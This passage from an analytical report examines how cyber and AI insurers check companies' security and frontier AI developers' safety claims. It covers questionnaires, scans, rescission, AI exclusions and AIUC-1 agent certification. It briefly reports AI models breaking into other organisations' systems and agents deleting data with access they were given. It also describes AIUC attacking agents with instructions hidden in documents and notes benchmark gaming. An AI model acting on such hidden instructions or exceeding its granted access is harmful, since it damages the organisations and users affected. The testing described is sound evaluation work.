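Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that investors who want change should buy shares and use their votes. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 did this successfully in 2021. It owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, but it persuaded enough other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. ExxonMobil's shares carry one vote each, but at Anthropic the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together choose all seven directors, so the same campaign could win every public vote without electing any of them.

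## How cyber insurers check a company's security

An insurer can press a company to change without winning a shareholder vote, because it can refuse cover, charge more or require the company to fix a problem first. Insurers have had this power over computer security since the 1990s, when they began selling cyber insurance, which pays for a company's losses from attacks on its systems and often for the lawsuits that follow. Frontier developers can also apply for this insurance, so it matters how insurers check what applicants tell them.

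### From application to claim

A company usually applies through a broker, who takes its completed application form to insurers. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, analysed 68 forms from the United States, Britain and Australia. The forms cover the company's size, its industry and the personal data it holds, and then its security controls. Typical questions are whether staff must use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and whether the company keeps daily offline backups.

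Most questions are about whether a control exists. Many forms include a question about intrusion detection, but Adriko and Nurse found none with detailed questions about how the company had set it up. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 34 earlier questionnaires from filings with US state regulators. The median questionnaire had 26 questions, and only one questionnaire covered the security budget. That answer might not help, because companies often can't separate security from other IT spending (*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors*, 2025).

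The insurer may also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems for weaknesses such as outdated software and convert the results into a score. Scans became more common with the spread of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, according to slides presented to the national association of US insurance regulators (NAIC, 2024). An outside scan can find an exposed login page, but it generally can't establish what protects the servers behind it.

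Large companies often don't fill in an application form. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who said brokers push them to assess larger companies through meetings and phone calls. A good underwriter can ask follow-up questions on a call, but some questions went unanswered. One interviewee suggested that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. Calls also leave less standardised data to compare with later claims.

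The insurer then sets a price, and the calculation can be simple for a small business. Romanosky and colleagues describe in a slide presentation one insurer that assumed a 0.20% chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It added its margin and charged $153 regardless of the customer's security.

Larger companies usually pay a base rate multiplied by several factors. In one schedule, a company with $100 million to $250 million in assets has a base rate of $7,000. A policy limit (the most the insurer will pay) of $10 million multiplies this by 4.786, to about $33,500. A California insurer's schedule multiplies the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the company has a written security policy and reviews it yearly, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it does neither. On a $33,500 premium, a company that does neither would pay $6,700 to $13,400 more than one that does both.

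Before cover starts, an insurer can demand improvements. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, lists 12 controls, including multi-factor authentication and tested backups, and a company that lacked any of them risked being refused cover. Insurers ask for less once the policy is in force. Woods and Moore found few contracts that withdrew cover if a customer stopped installing security updates, and thought brokers' commissions might be one reason. A broker paid a percentage of the premium gains more by negotiating broad cover than by securing a lower price in exchange for stricter duties.

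Policies usually last a year, so the insurer can question the company again at renewal, but how thoroughly it does so depends on competition. US cyber insurance rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarterly fall after seven years of increases, according to NAIC (2025). When insurers are competing for customers, a company that dislikes the questions can switch to another insurer. Woods and Moore describe brokers steering applicants towards the least demanding insurers, which pushes insurers to lower their requirements.

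After an attack, specialists investigate how the intruders got in, and the insurer may compare what it learns with the company's answers on its insurance application. This can be the first time anyone checks those answers against the company's internal systems.

### How much a "yes" is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much an insurer learns from each step. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants have a control. On the application form, 95% of those 600 say they have it, but so do 200 of the 400 that don't. Some of those 200 are lying, while others misunderstand the question or don't know that the control covers only part of their network. The insurer then runs a scan that detects the control in 90% of the companies that have it and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that don't.

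| Applicants | Have the control | Lack it | Probability of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Answer "yes" | 570 | 200 | 74% |
| Answer "yes" and the scan detects the control | 513 | 40 | 93% |
| Answer "yes" but the scan doesn't detect it | 57 | 160 | 26% |

The scan is useful mainly because it separates most of the 200 false answers from the true ones. This works only if its errors are independent of the applicants' errors. If MFA on the firewall leads both the company and the scan to the same wrong answer, the insurer gains much less.

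Without a scan, the insurer has to treat all 770 companies that answered "yes" alike. Suppose a company with the control has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim each year, and a company without it has a 6% chance. To break even, the insurer must charge every company that answers "yes" about $30,400. With the scan, it could charge companies that pass about $22,900. Most careful companies pay about $7,500 extra because the insurer can't identify the false answers, which is the adverse selection problem Akerlof described.

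Insurers could learn some of what a scan shows by asking better questions. In *Rethinking cyber insurance questions to find real risk*, the security consultant Munro (2025) recommends asking where a control doesn't apply or is known to be weaker. If this reduced the share of companies without the control that falsely answer "yes" from half to a fifth, a "yes" would raise the probability that a company has the control to 88%, even without a scan.

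### Rescission and the Travelers case

Rescission means cancelling a policy from its start because the applicant misstated a material fact. According to Reed Smith (2022), the insurer Travelers sold a $1 million cyber policy in April 2022 to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS's president had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA). In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, apparently its second in two years. Travelers then discovered that MFA protected only the firewall, not the servers or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

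Travelers sued on 6 July, saying it would not have issued the policy had it known how ICS actually used multi-factor authentication, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, so the court never had to decide whether ICS had misled anyone. Insurance Journal reports that they agreed the policy would not cover anyone for any past or future claim.

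Travelers discovered the problem only after the loss. The signed answer gave it grounds to rescind the policy and avoid paying, but had not prevented the attack. Rescission can improve security only by deterring other companies, if they see what happened to ICS and either answer truthfully or install the control.

If deterrence cut false answers in the invented example from half to a tenth, a "yes" would be 93% likely to be true, the same as with the scan. A company that admits to lacking the control would pay about $54,800, so a false "yes" saves it roughly $24,400 a year. But if the insurer always discovered the lie after a claim, the company would also have a 6% chance of losing a $1 million payment, an expected cost of $60,000. Lying would save the company money on average only if the insurer caught fewer than about 41% of false answers.

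But the threat won't deter an applicant who misunderstands the question. A false answer can also go unnoticed for a long time. With a 6% chance of a claim each year, the average wait for the first one is about 17 years. So an investor can't assume that anyone has verified a company's security just because it has cyber insurance. If the company's answers were false, the insurer may also void the policy after an attack.

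Insurers have reasons not to rescind policies too often, since customers won't buy policies they don't expect to pay out. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, cites a study by the broker Willis Towers Watson in which 92% of notifications of potential losses fell within the policy's cover. But insurers seem to be scrutinizing claims more closely. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that companies were recovering a smaller share of their breach costs, and that disputes were often about whether they had actually enforced MFA.

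### Does underwriting improve security?

Price gives companies little reason to improve their security. Of the 69 pricing schedules that Romanosky and colleagues examined, 30 did not take account of an applicant's security. Several insurers admitted that they had little data. One had received no claims in three years, and another estimated trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans. Some based their prices on competitors' prices.

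Woods and Moore's underwriters offered discounts for good security overall, but couldn't say how much any single control was worth. Most controls cost far more than the discount they earn, so a company needs other reasons to adopt them. Buyers still complain about how little they save. Adam Abresch of the insurance broker Acrisure told Cybersecurity Dive that companies need tools for detecting intruders to get cover, but don't always get a lower price or better terms for having them.

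Threatening to refuse cover appears to work better. In a 2025 University of California, Berkeley study of healthcare organisations, 80% of respondents said they had added controls, staff or audits to qualify for insurance, according to FIR Risk Advisory's *E72* (2025). The respondents were describing their own motives, and some might have made the changes anyway. Still, the effect is much larger than any Woods and Moore found before ransomware claims surged.

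Marsh McLennan studied whether the required controls prevent attacks by comparing companies' answers to its questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from the year ending in November 2021. For each control, it divided the probability of an incident among companies that answered "no" by the probability among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

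| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Sending staff test phishing emails at least yearly | 1.76 |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data together | 1.44 |

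The result for hardening is weaker than it looks because about 96% of companies reported hardening their systems. The ratio therefore depends on the few that didn't, and those companies had probably neglected other security measures. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately, even though companies that have one tend to have others. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, so it benefits if customers believe that the right controls reduce claims.

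False answers may partly explain the low figures for MFA. In the invented example, lacking the control triples the risk of a claim, but a study that compared "yes" with "no" answers would find a ratio of only 1.8. Investigators' reports suggest that MFA matters a great deal. *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Team Cymru, says Woods has found that stolen credentials and a lack of enforced MFA were the root cause of roughly 40% to 60% of incidents.

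Scans don't rely on what the applicant says. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents. Bitsight sells those measures, and insurers and brokers, including At-Bay and Gallagher Re, have produced similar studies. Much of this evidence therefore comes from companies with a commercial interest in the result.

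A correlation may also reflect good management in general. A later Marsh McLennan study linked robust incident planning to a 13% lower likelihood of having an incident, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). A response plan mainly limits the damage after a break-in, so companies that have one may suffer fewer incidents because they are more careful about everything. Over 80% of the forms that Adriko and Nurse studied had no questions about how the applicant would respond to an incident.

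*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares cyber insurers' loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums. The best quarter of insurers had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's over eight years. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't fully explain these differences, and credits careful selection of customers, mandatory controls and security advice.

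These results show that some insurers choose customers well, but provide weaker evidence that customers became safer. An insurer that rejects a careless company reduces its own losses, but the company may buy cover from a competitor and change nothing. Luck alone would also produce a gap between insurers ranked by their results. The paper acknowledges that most scholars doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because criminals may be more likely to attack if they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes cyber insurance as profitable overall, but this doesn't show that customers became safer, because an insurer can make money by charging enough for poor security.

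Insurers probably do the most good after an attack. All nine underwriters in Woods and Moore's study thought that response services, such as lawyers and forensic investigators, reduced losses. Most policies still emphasise response, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025). The institute notes that insurers are among the few organisations that can use claims to see which controls work.

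### How legal privilege hides the findings

Insurers often don't get the information they need to learn from a claim. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers usually run the response to a breach because communications with a lawyer can be privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit can't demand to see them. To protect that privilege, lawyers restrict what investigators write down and increasingly tell them not to produce a final report.

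Insurers almost never receive written findings, even though they pay for the investigation. Instead, the lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone. One participant described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers keep copies or take photographs. An insurer compared the process to a "game of telephone" because the findings passed through several people before reaching the insurer.

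Insurers have practical reasons to accept this. They often cover the lawsuits that follow a breach, so a damaging report could cost them money. Some fear losing customers if they demand more, and one interviewee said that most insurers wouldn't know how to read a forensic report. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a few insurers that had made payment conditional on seeing the report, and of one that had drafted a policy requiring disclosure.

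After a serious incident, a frontier developer's lawyers would have the same reasons for secrecy. An insurer that wanted to learn from the incident would need a contract, agreed beforehand, that gave it a right to the findings.

### Testing a handful of developers

Cyber insurers can compare thousands of fairly similar companies. If all 1,000 applicants in the invented example bought cover, they would make about 36 claims a year, enough for an insurer to start seeing which controls matter. Nine frontier developers with the same risks would make about one claim every three years, so even after decades an insurer might still be unable to tell whether a safeguard had prevented claims or the developers had been lucky.

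Data on ordinary breaches are plentiful. NetDiligence (2025), a cyber risk services company, analysed 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. These claims can help an insurer estimate how likely a developer is to have a password stolen or suffer a ransomware attack, although AI is changing how criminals work. But they provide almost no information about how often a model gives users dangerous help or acts against its developer's intentions.

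Cyber insurers also benefit from standard controls. Multi-factor authentication works in much the same way at a hospital and an AI company, and applicants can follow established security standards such as ISO 27001. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Safeguards on a model's behaviour are less standardised and can change while a policy is in force.

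Outsiders can check some of a developer's security. A scan can find an outdated server, and anyone with an account can test how a public model responds to dangerous requests. But neither method works for models that the developer uses only internally, or for the permissions that determine which employees can copy the weights. To check those, an insurer would need to inspect records and systems inside the company.

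### The developer claims that cyber underwriting can check

Cyber insurers are well placed to check claims about access control. If a developer says that all its staff use multi-factor authentication, an insurer can ask for configuration records and a list of exceptions. It can also check whether the developer limits administrator rights, installs security updates on time and watches for unusual logins. These checks matter for safety because a thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters.

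Underwriters can check part of a developer's claim that its model weights are secure. They could ask how many people have access to the weights, whether anyone would notice a large download, and when outsiders last tried to break in. But a standard questionnaire is unlikely to cover this well. Romanosky and colleagues found that questionnaires concentrated on sensitive data such as payment cards and medical records, for which a breach leads to familiar legal costs.

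Insurers also have less at stake than the developer when someone steals model weights. Romanosky and colleagues list theft of intellectual property among the common exclusions, though some policies make an exception for theft through a breach. Policy limits were typically $10 million to $25 million, and companies that combined several policies could get a few hundred million in coverage. A developer worth over a trillion dollars has much more to lose, and its insurers may not have to pay for what the thief later does with the model.

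Governments are among the attackers that most worry frontier developers, and insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to state-backed attacks. The drug company Merck had sought $1.4 billion over NotPetya, a 2017 attack linked to a foreign state, and a New Jersey appeals court upheld its claims in 2023. In 2024 the Lloyd's market issued guidance that insurers covering such attacks should do so in a "controlled and measurable way", according to Cybersecurity Dive. An insurer that excludes attacks by foreign governments has little financial reason to test whether a developer could withstand one.

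Cyber underwriters mostly cannot check claims about how a model behaves. A developer could truthfully answer every question about passwords, backups and updates without having tested whether its models help people build weapons. The standard questions are also designed to assess how well a company keeps intruders out of its own systems. An underwriter could confirm that every employee used MFA without learning that the developer's models had broken into other organisations' systems, as four of Anthropic's did.

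## Insurance against AI harm: what underwriters test and exclude

An insurer has a financial reason to check how a model behaves only if its policy covers harm the model causes. At the end of 2026, many business policies leave that coverage unclear.

### Policies that don't mention AI

Lawyers use the term "silent AI" for cover under policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses. Traditional policies have absorbed these losses because nothing in the wording excluded them (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

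The insurer Chubb warns buyers that one AI incident can trigger several policies, and that wordings "vary considerably" between insurers. Suppose a company's customer service AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write text, gives a customer bad advice and leaks her records. The leak may fall under the company's cyber policy. The advice may fall under its errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which pays when a mistake in a product or service costs a customer money. If shareholders sue the executives for poor oversight, the executives will claim on their directors and officers (D&O) policy.

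Coverage is even less clear when an AI agent causes a loss by itself. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* identifies the central question as whether such a loss counts as an insured event at all. For example, a cyber policy might pay if an intruder deletes a database, but it might not if an agent deletes one using access its owner gave it, because there was no break-in.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in silent cover, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* in Insurance Business. The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote with people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. AIUC sells specialised AI cover, so it benefits if insurers worry about silent cover. But if the estimate is roughly right, insurers have accepted most of this risk without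 pricing it and have had little reason to ask how the models behave.

### Exclusions

Insurers faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary property and liability policies were covering computer attacks. They added exclusions, and the market for separate cyber policies boomed. Lyons sees insurers repeating this pattern with AI, but faster.

The first standard AI exclusions came from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional forms, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

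| Form | Cover it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms define generative AI broadly, to include any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. A frontier developer would lose most of its cover for injuries caused by its main product, while a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would lose little cover.

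The wording is also open to dispute. Lyons describes an AI camera on a production line that wrongly approves thousands of defective parts. An insurer could argue that each approval is a "response" and refuse to pay, while the manufacturer could reply that a camera that sorts parts doesn't generate anything.

Some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies that excludes claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. In a frontier developer's policy, it would exclude almost any lawsuit about the business. AIG and Great American also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI, although AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

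Permission to use an exclusion therefore doesn't prove that customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were filing to use the Verisk forms, but that nobody would know how widely insurers were applying them until policies came up for renewal. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

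### Specialised cover

A few companies sell policies that expressly cover AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered one, aiSure, since 2018. It can back a seller's promise that its AI will perform to a stated standard.

Armilla, a Toronto company, launched its AI insurance in April 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups called syndicates share risks. Armilla now offers up to $25 million of cover per company. It tests a model before insuring it and can pay if performance later deteriorates. In an example reported by the Financial Times, a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time might trigger a payment if its accuracy fell to 85%. The underwriter therefore has good reason to measure the model carefully at the start. But the policy insures against a drop in performance, so a customer could buy it for a model that was mediocre from the start.

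Testudo, a startup that went through Lloyd's accelerator programme, covers companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a generative AI endorsement from AXA XL. Since 2024, this endorsement has extended some cyber policies to risks of building a model, such as an attacker corrupting the training data. CFC, a specialist insurer, has added AI wording to its technology E&O policies.

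AIUC reportedly offers up to $50 million in coverage for losses caused by AI agents. It argues in its study that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they coordinate.

### How AIUC tests an agent

AIUC has published more about its testing than most of its competitors. The San Francisco startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and its founders had previously worked at Anthropic and METR (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was one of the investors.

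A company has to certify its agent against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, before it can buy the insurance. The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The audit firm Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The applicant chooses which agents to submit, and AIUC looks for gaps and helps close them.

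An outside auditor then collects the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. These are much stronger evidence than a "yes" on a cyber insurance form. AIUC also attacks the agent with thousands of prompts based on real incidents, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

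ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to buy a policy this way. It announced its cover on 11 February (ElevenLabs, 2026). AIUC ran 5,835 tests on the agents across 14 categories of risk. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but its announcement doesn't give the number of failures.

Even if the agents had passed all 5,835 tests, AIUC could be only 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,900 similar attacks would succeed. The tests also covered 14 risks, or about 417 tests for each if AIUC divided them evenly. Passing all 417 would rule out, with the same confidence, only a failure rate above about one in 140 for that risk. ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform, so even a rare weakness could affect many people.

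According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and traditional insurers back it. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. Its announcement doesn't include the policy limit or the exact trigger for payment, so an outsider can't tell whether the insurer pays as soon as a mistake costs money or only after a customer makes a legal claim.

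### Who checks the checker

AIUC performs most of the important tasks in its own scheme:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside advisers |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and the auditor | The company seeking the certificate |
| Collect evidence and write the audit report | The auditor |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
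| Sell the insurance | AIUC, backed by traditional insurers |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser compares AIUC-1's incentives to those of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC earns more if it certifies more agents, and auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they audit.

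AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This gives AIUC an incentive that a rating agency lacks, since a rating agency doesn't have to buy the bonds it rates. But the strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC and the insurers behind it share the losses. If those insurers pay nearly everything, AIUC risks mainly its reputation and its future business with them.

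Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 certificate useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to an agent, but advises buyers to check what the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company could certify one version of its product and sell another with different tools. He also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

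### What a product test leaves unknown about the developer

Specialised insurers mostly test products that other companies have built on a frontier developer's model. An ElevenLabs agent, for example, can use a language model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. ElevenLabs adds its own instructions and a moderation system that can end an unsafe conversation. If the agent refuses a dangerous request during a test, the refusal may come from ElevenLabs' safeguards, so the same model might answer that request in another company's product.

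This is the right test for a business that wants to know whether its voice agent will mislead customers, but an investor in the developer learns little from it. The developer may use stronger models internally, protect its model weights poorly, or routinely skip the tests in its safety framework. None of this would necessarily affect how a voice agent answers questions about a delivery.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two AIUC-1 requirements that address extreme misuse. A company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this area, so a company could perhaps meet one by citing the model developer's published safeguards. The certificate would then be based on the developer's own claim, but a reader might mistake it for independent confirmation.

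ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification. Reusing evidence in this way avoids repeated examination of the same safeguard. But if the shared safeguard has a flaw, every certified agent that relies on it may have that flaw too, and testing each agent alone won't show how likely they are to fail together.

The developer can also change the underlying model between quarterly tests. If it replaced the model a week after a test, the agent could run on the new model for almost three months before AIUC had to attack it again.

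### The insurance of OpenAI and Anthropic

Insurers that cover a developer directly have a better reason to examine it, but the known amounts of cover are small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon, though one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under California's SB 53.

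According to the same report, OpenAI had also considered setting aside money from investors to pay future claims and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Either arrangement would make OpenAI's investors bear the losses without the chance an underwriter has to ask questions first. A captive that bought reinsurance could bring outside scrutiny, because the reinsurer would have its own money at risk.

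In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than OpenAI's reported insurance cover, to authors and publishers who accused it of downloading their books from two pirate libraries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs, which implies roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

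The shortfall isn't evidence that insurers thought Anthropic's models were dangerous. Abrams (2025), who heads claims at a specialty insurer, notes that policies often exclude intellectual property disputes. The case was also about how Anthropic had obtained books, which an insurer could in principle have checked in download records before selling a policy. Claims about how a future model will behave are much harder to check.

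Anthropic's prospectus warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

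Outside testing could help a well-funded insurer that doesn't know what to charge for a risk, but it would do nothing for one that understands the risk and lacks the capacity to cover the losses.

Anthropic has also taken on some of its customers' risk. Sellers reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of another party with no maximum. If many customers claimed under them at once, Anthropic would in effect be their insurer, but its own insurance policies would still have limits.

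For now, Anthropic can afford a large uninsured loss. It has roughly $248 billion in cash after its share sale, by the estimate given earlier, which is enough to pay the copyright settlement more than 160 times. An insurer that threatened to withdraw a few hundred million dollars of cover would therefore have little influence over Anthropic's safety decisions.

### Why underwriters struggle to set a price

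In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that insurers often can't get the evidence they need to price AI risk. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises its two main complaints.

Gallagher Re's first complaint was that most insurers couldn't have Anthropic's Mythos model examined, because Anthropic had limited it to selected partners over its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The broker warned that if such restrictions became normal and developers shut out independent evaluators, insurers would be pricing uncertainty rather than measurable risk.

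Suppose a policy would pay $100 million after a serious incident. The insurer's expected annual loss is $100,000 if the chance of an incident each year is 0.1%, and $5 million if it is 5%. An insurer that can't tell which figure is closer to the truth may ask for a premium near the top of that range, which would drive careful developers away.

Restricted access is a weaker obstacle than Gallagher Re suggests, at least for a developer's own insurer. The UK AI Security Institute has tested Mythos, and a developer that wanted insurance could give access to a tester chosen by the underwriter. Restricted access is a bigger obstacle for an insurer covering a hospital that criminals might attack with such a model, because that insurer has no contract with the developer. Even for that insurer, restrictions on one model make only a limited difference. The institute found that OpenAI's publicly available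 GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests.

Gallagher Re's second complaint, about benchmarks, is stronger because it also applies to models that anyone can use. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and the broker found several reasons why a good score doesn't predict losses:

- A model can score well and still invent facts or misread an instruction.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
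- Narrow tests encourage models to behave alike, so a weakness in one is more likely to exist in others.
- The tests don't measure whether many customers could suffer the same failure at once.
- Users can give a deployed model an effectively unlimited variety of inputs.

Scores on several popular benchmarks are also too close to the maximum to separate good risks from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored about 95% on a test of advanced science questions.

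AI insurers, unlike cyber insurers, have too few past claims to show how test results relate to losses. This is a bigger barrier to better testing than cost. Gallagher Re reports that running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which is little compared with a policy worth millions.

### What exclusions reveal about safety

The exclusions can look like insurers' judgment that AI is unsafe. Their reluctance seems more credible than a critic's warning because they have money at stake and no obvious reason to flatter the developers. The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called the warning in Anthropic's prospectus "a signal", according to Insurance Business' *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026).

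Insurers regularly cover dangerous activities when they can estimate the losses, and they charge accordingly, as they do for oil rigs and racing drivers. An insurer that excludes a risk altogether may be worried less about the average loss than about being unable to estimate it. One executive at the insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI was "too much of a black box". *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for their companies and found that more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, so a lack of customers doesn't explain the exclusions.

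Correlated claims would give insurers a reason to exclude AI even if they knew the average loss exactly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, and has $20 million to pay claims. Its expected losses are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that claims exceed $20 million is less than 0.2%. If the businesses all use the same model and incur the loss together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 losses at once.

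The wording of the exclusions fits this explanation, since both the Verisk forms and W.R. Berkley's exclusion apply to a whole technology, regardless of how carefully a particular model was tested. Ordinary US home insurance similarly excludes nuclear accidents however far the house is from a reactor, so a homeowner can't judge the safety of the local reactor from the policy.

Insurers can't price frontier AI partly because developers haven't given them evidence that would rule out very large losses, so the missing data doesn't show that AI is safe. The exclusions are reasonable evidence that nobody has satisfied insurers that AI is safe, but weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. An insurer's decisions would reveal much more about a particular developer if it tested two developers in the same way, then covered one and refused the other.

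## Why insurers may have little reason to inspect for catastrophe

An insurer that agreed to cover catastrophic AI harm would still limit what it pays. If its inspectors halved the chance of a disaster, that might save the public a great deal of money but save the insurer almost none.

### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers can set and enforce safety standards, sometimes better than governments do. Economists usually expect insurance to make people less careful, because those who are covered for a loss have less reason to prevent it, a problem known as moral hazard.

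Their first premise is that insurers profit from safety. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium and win customers. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, mentions discounts, often of 20%, for car owners who install a tracking device that deters thieves.

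Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that such measures mostly undo carelessness that the insurance itself encouraged. Insurance reduces harm only if customers end up safer than they would be without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports another of their points, that an insurer can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a competitor, who can charge less because the risk has fallen. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in risk not falling, since without risk they would have nothing to sell.

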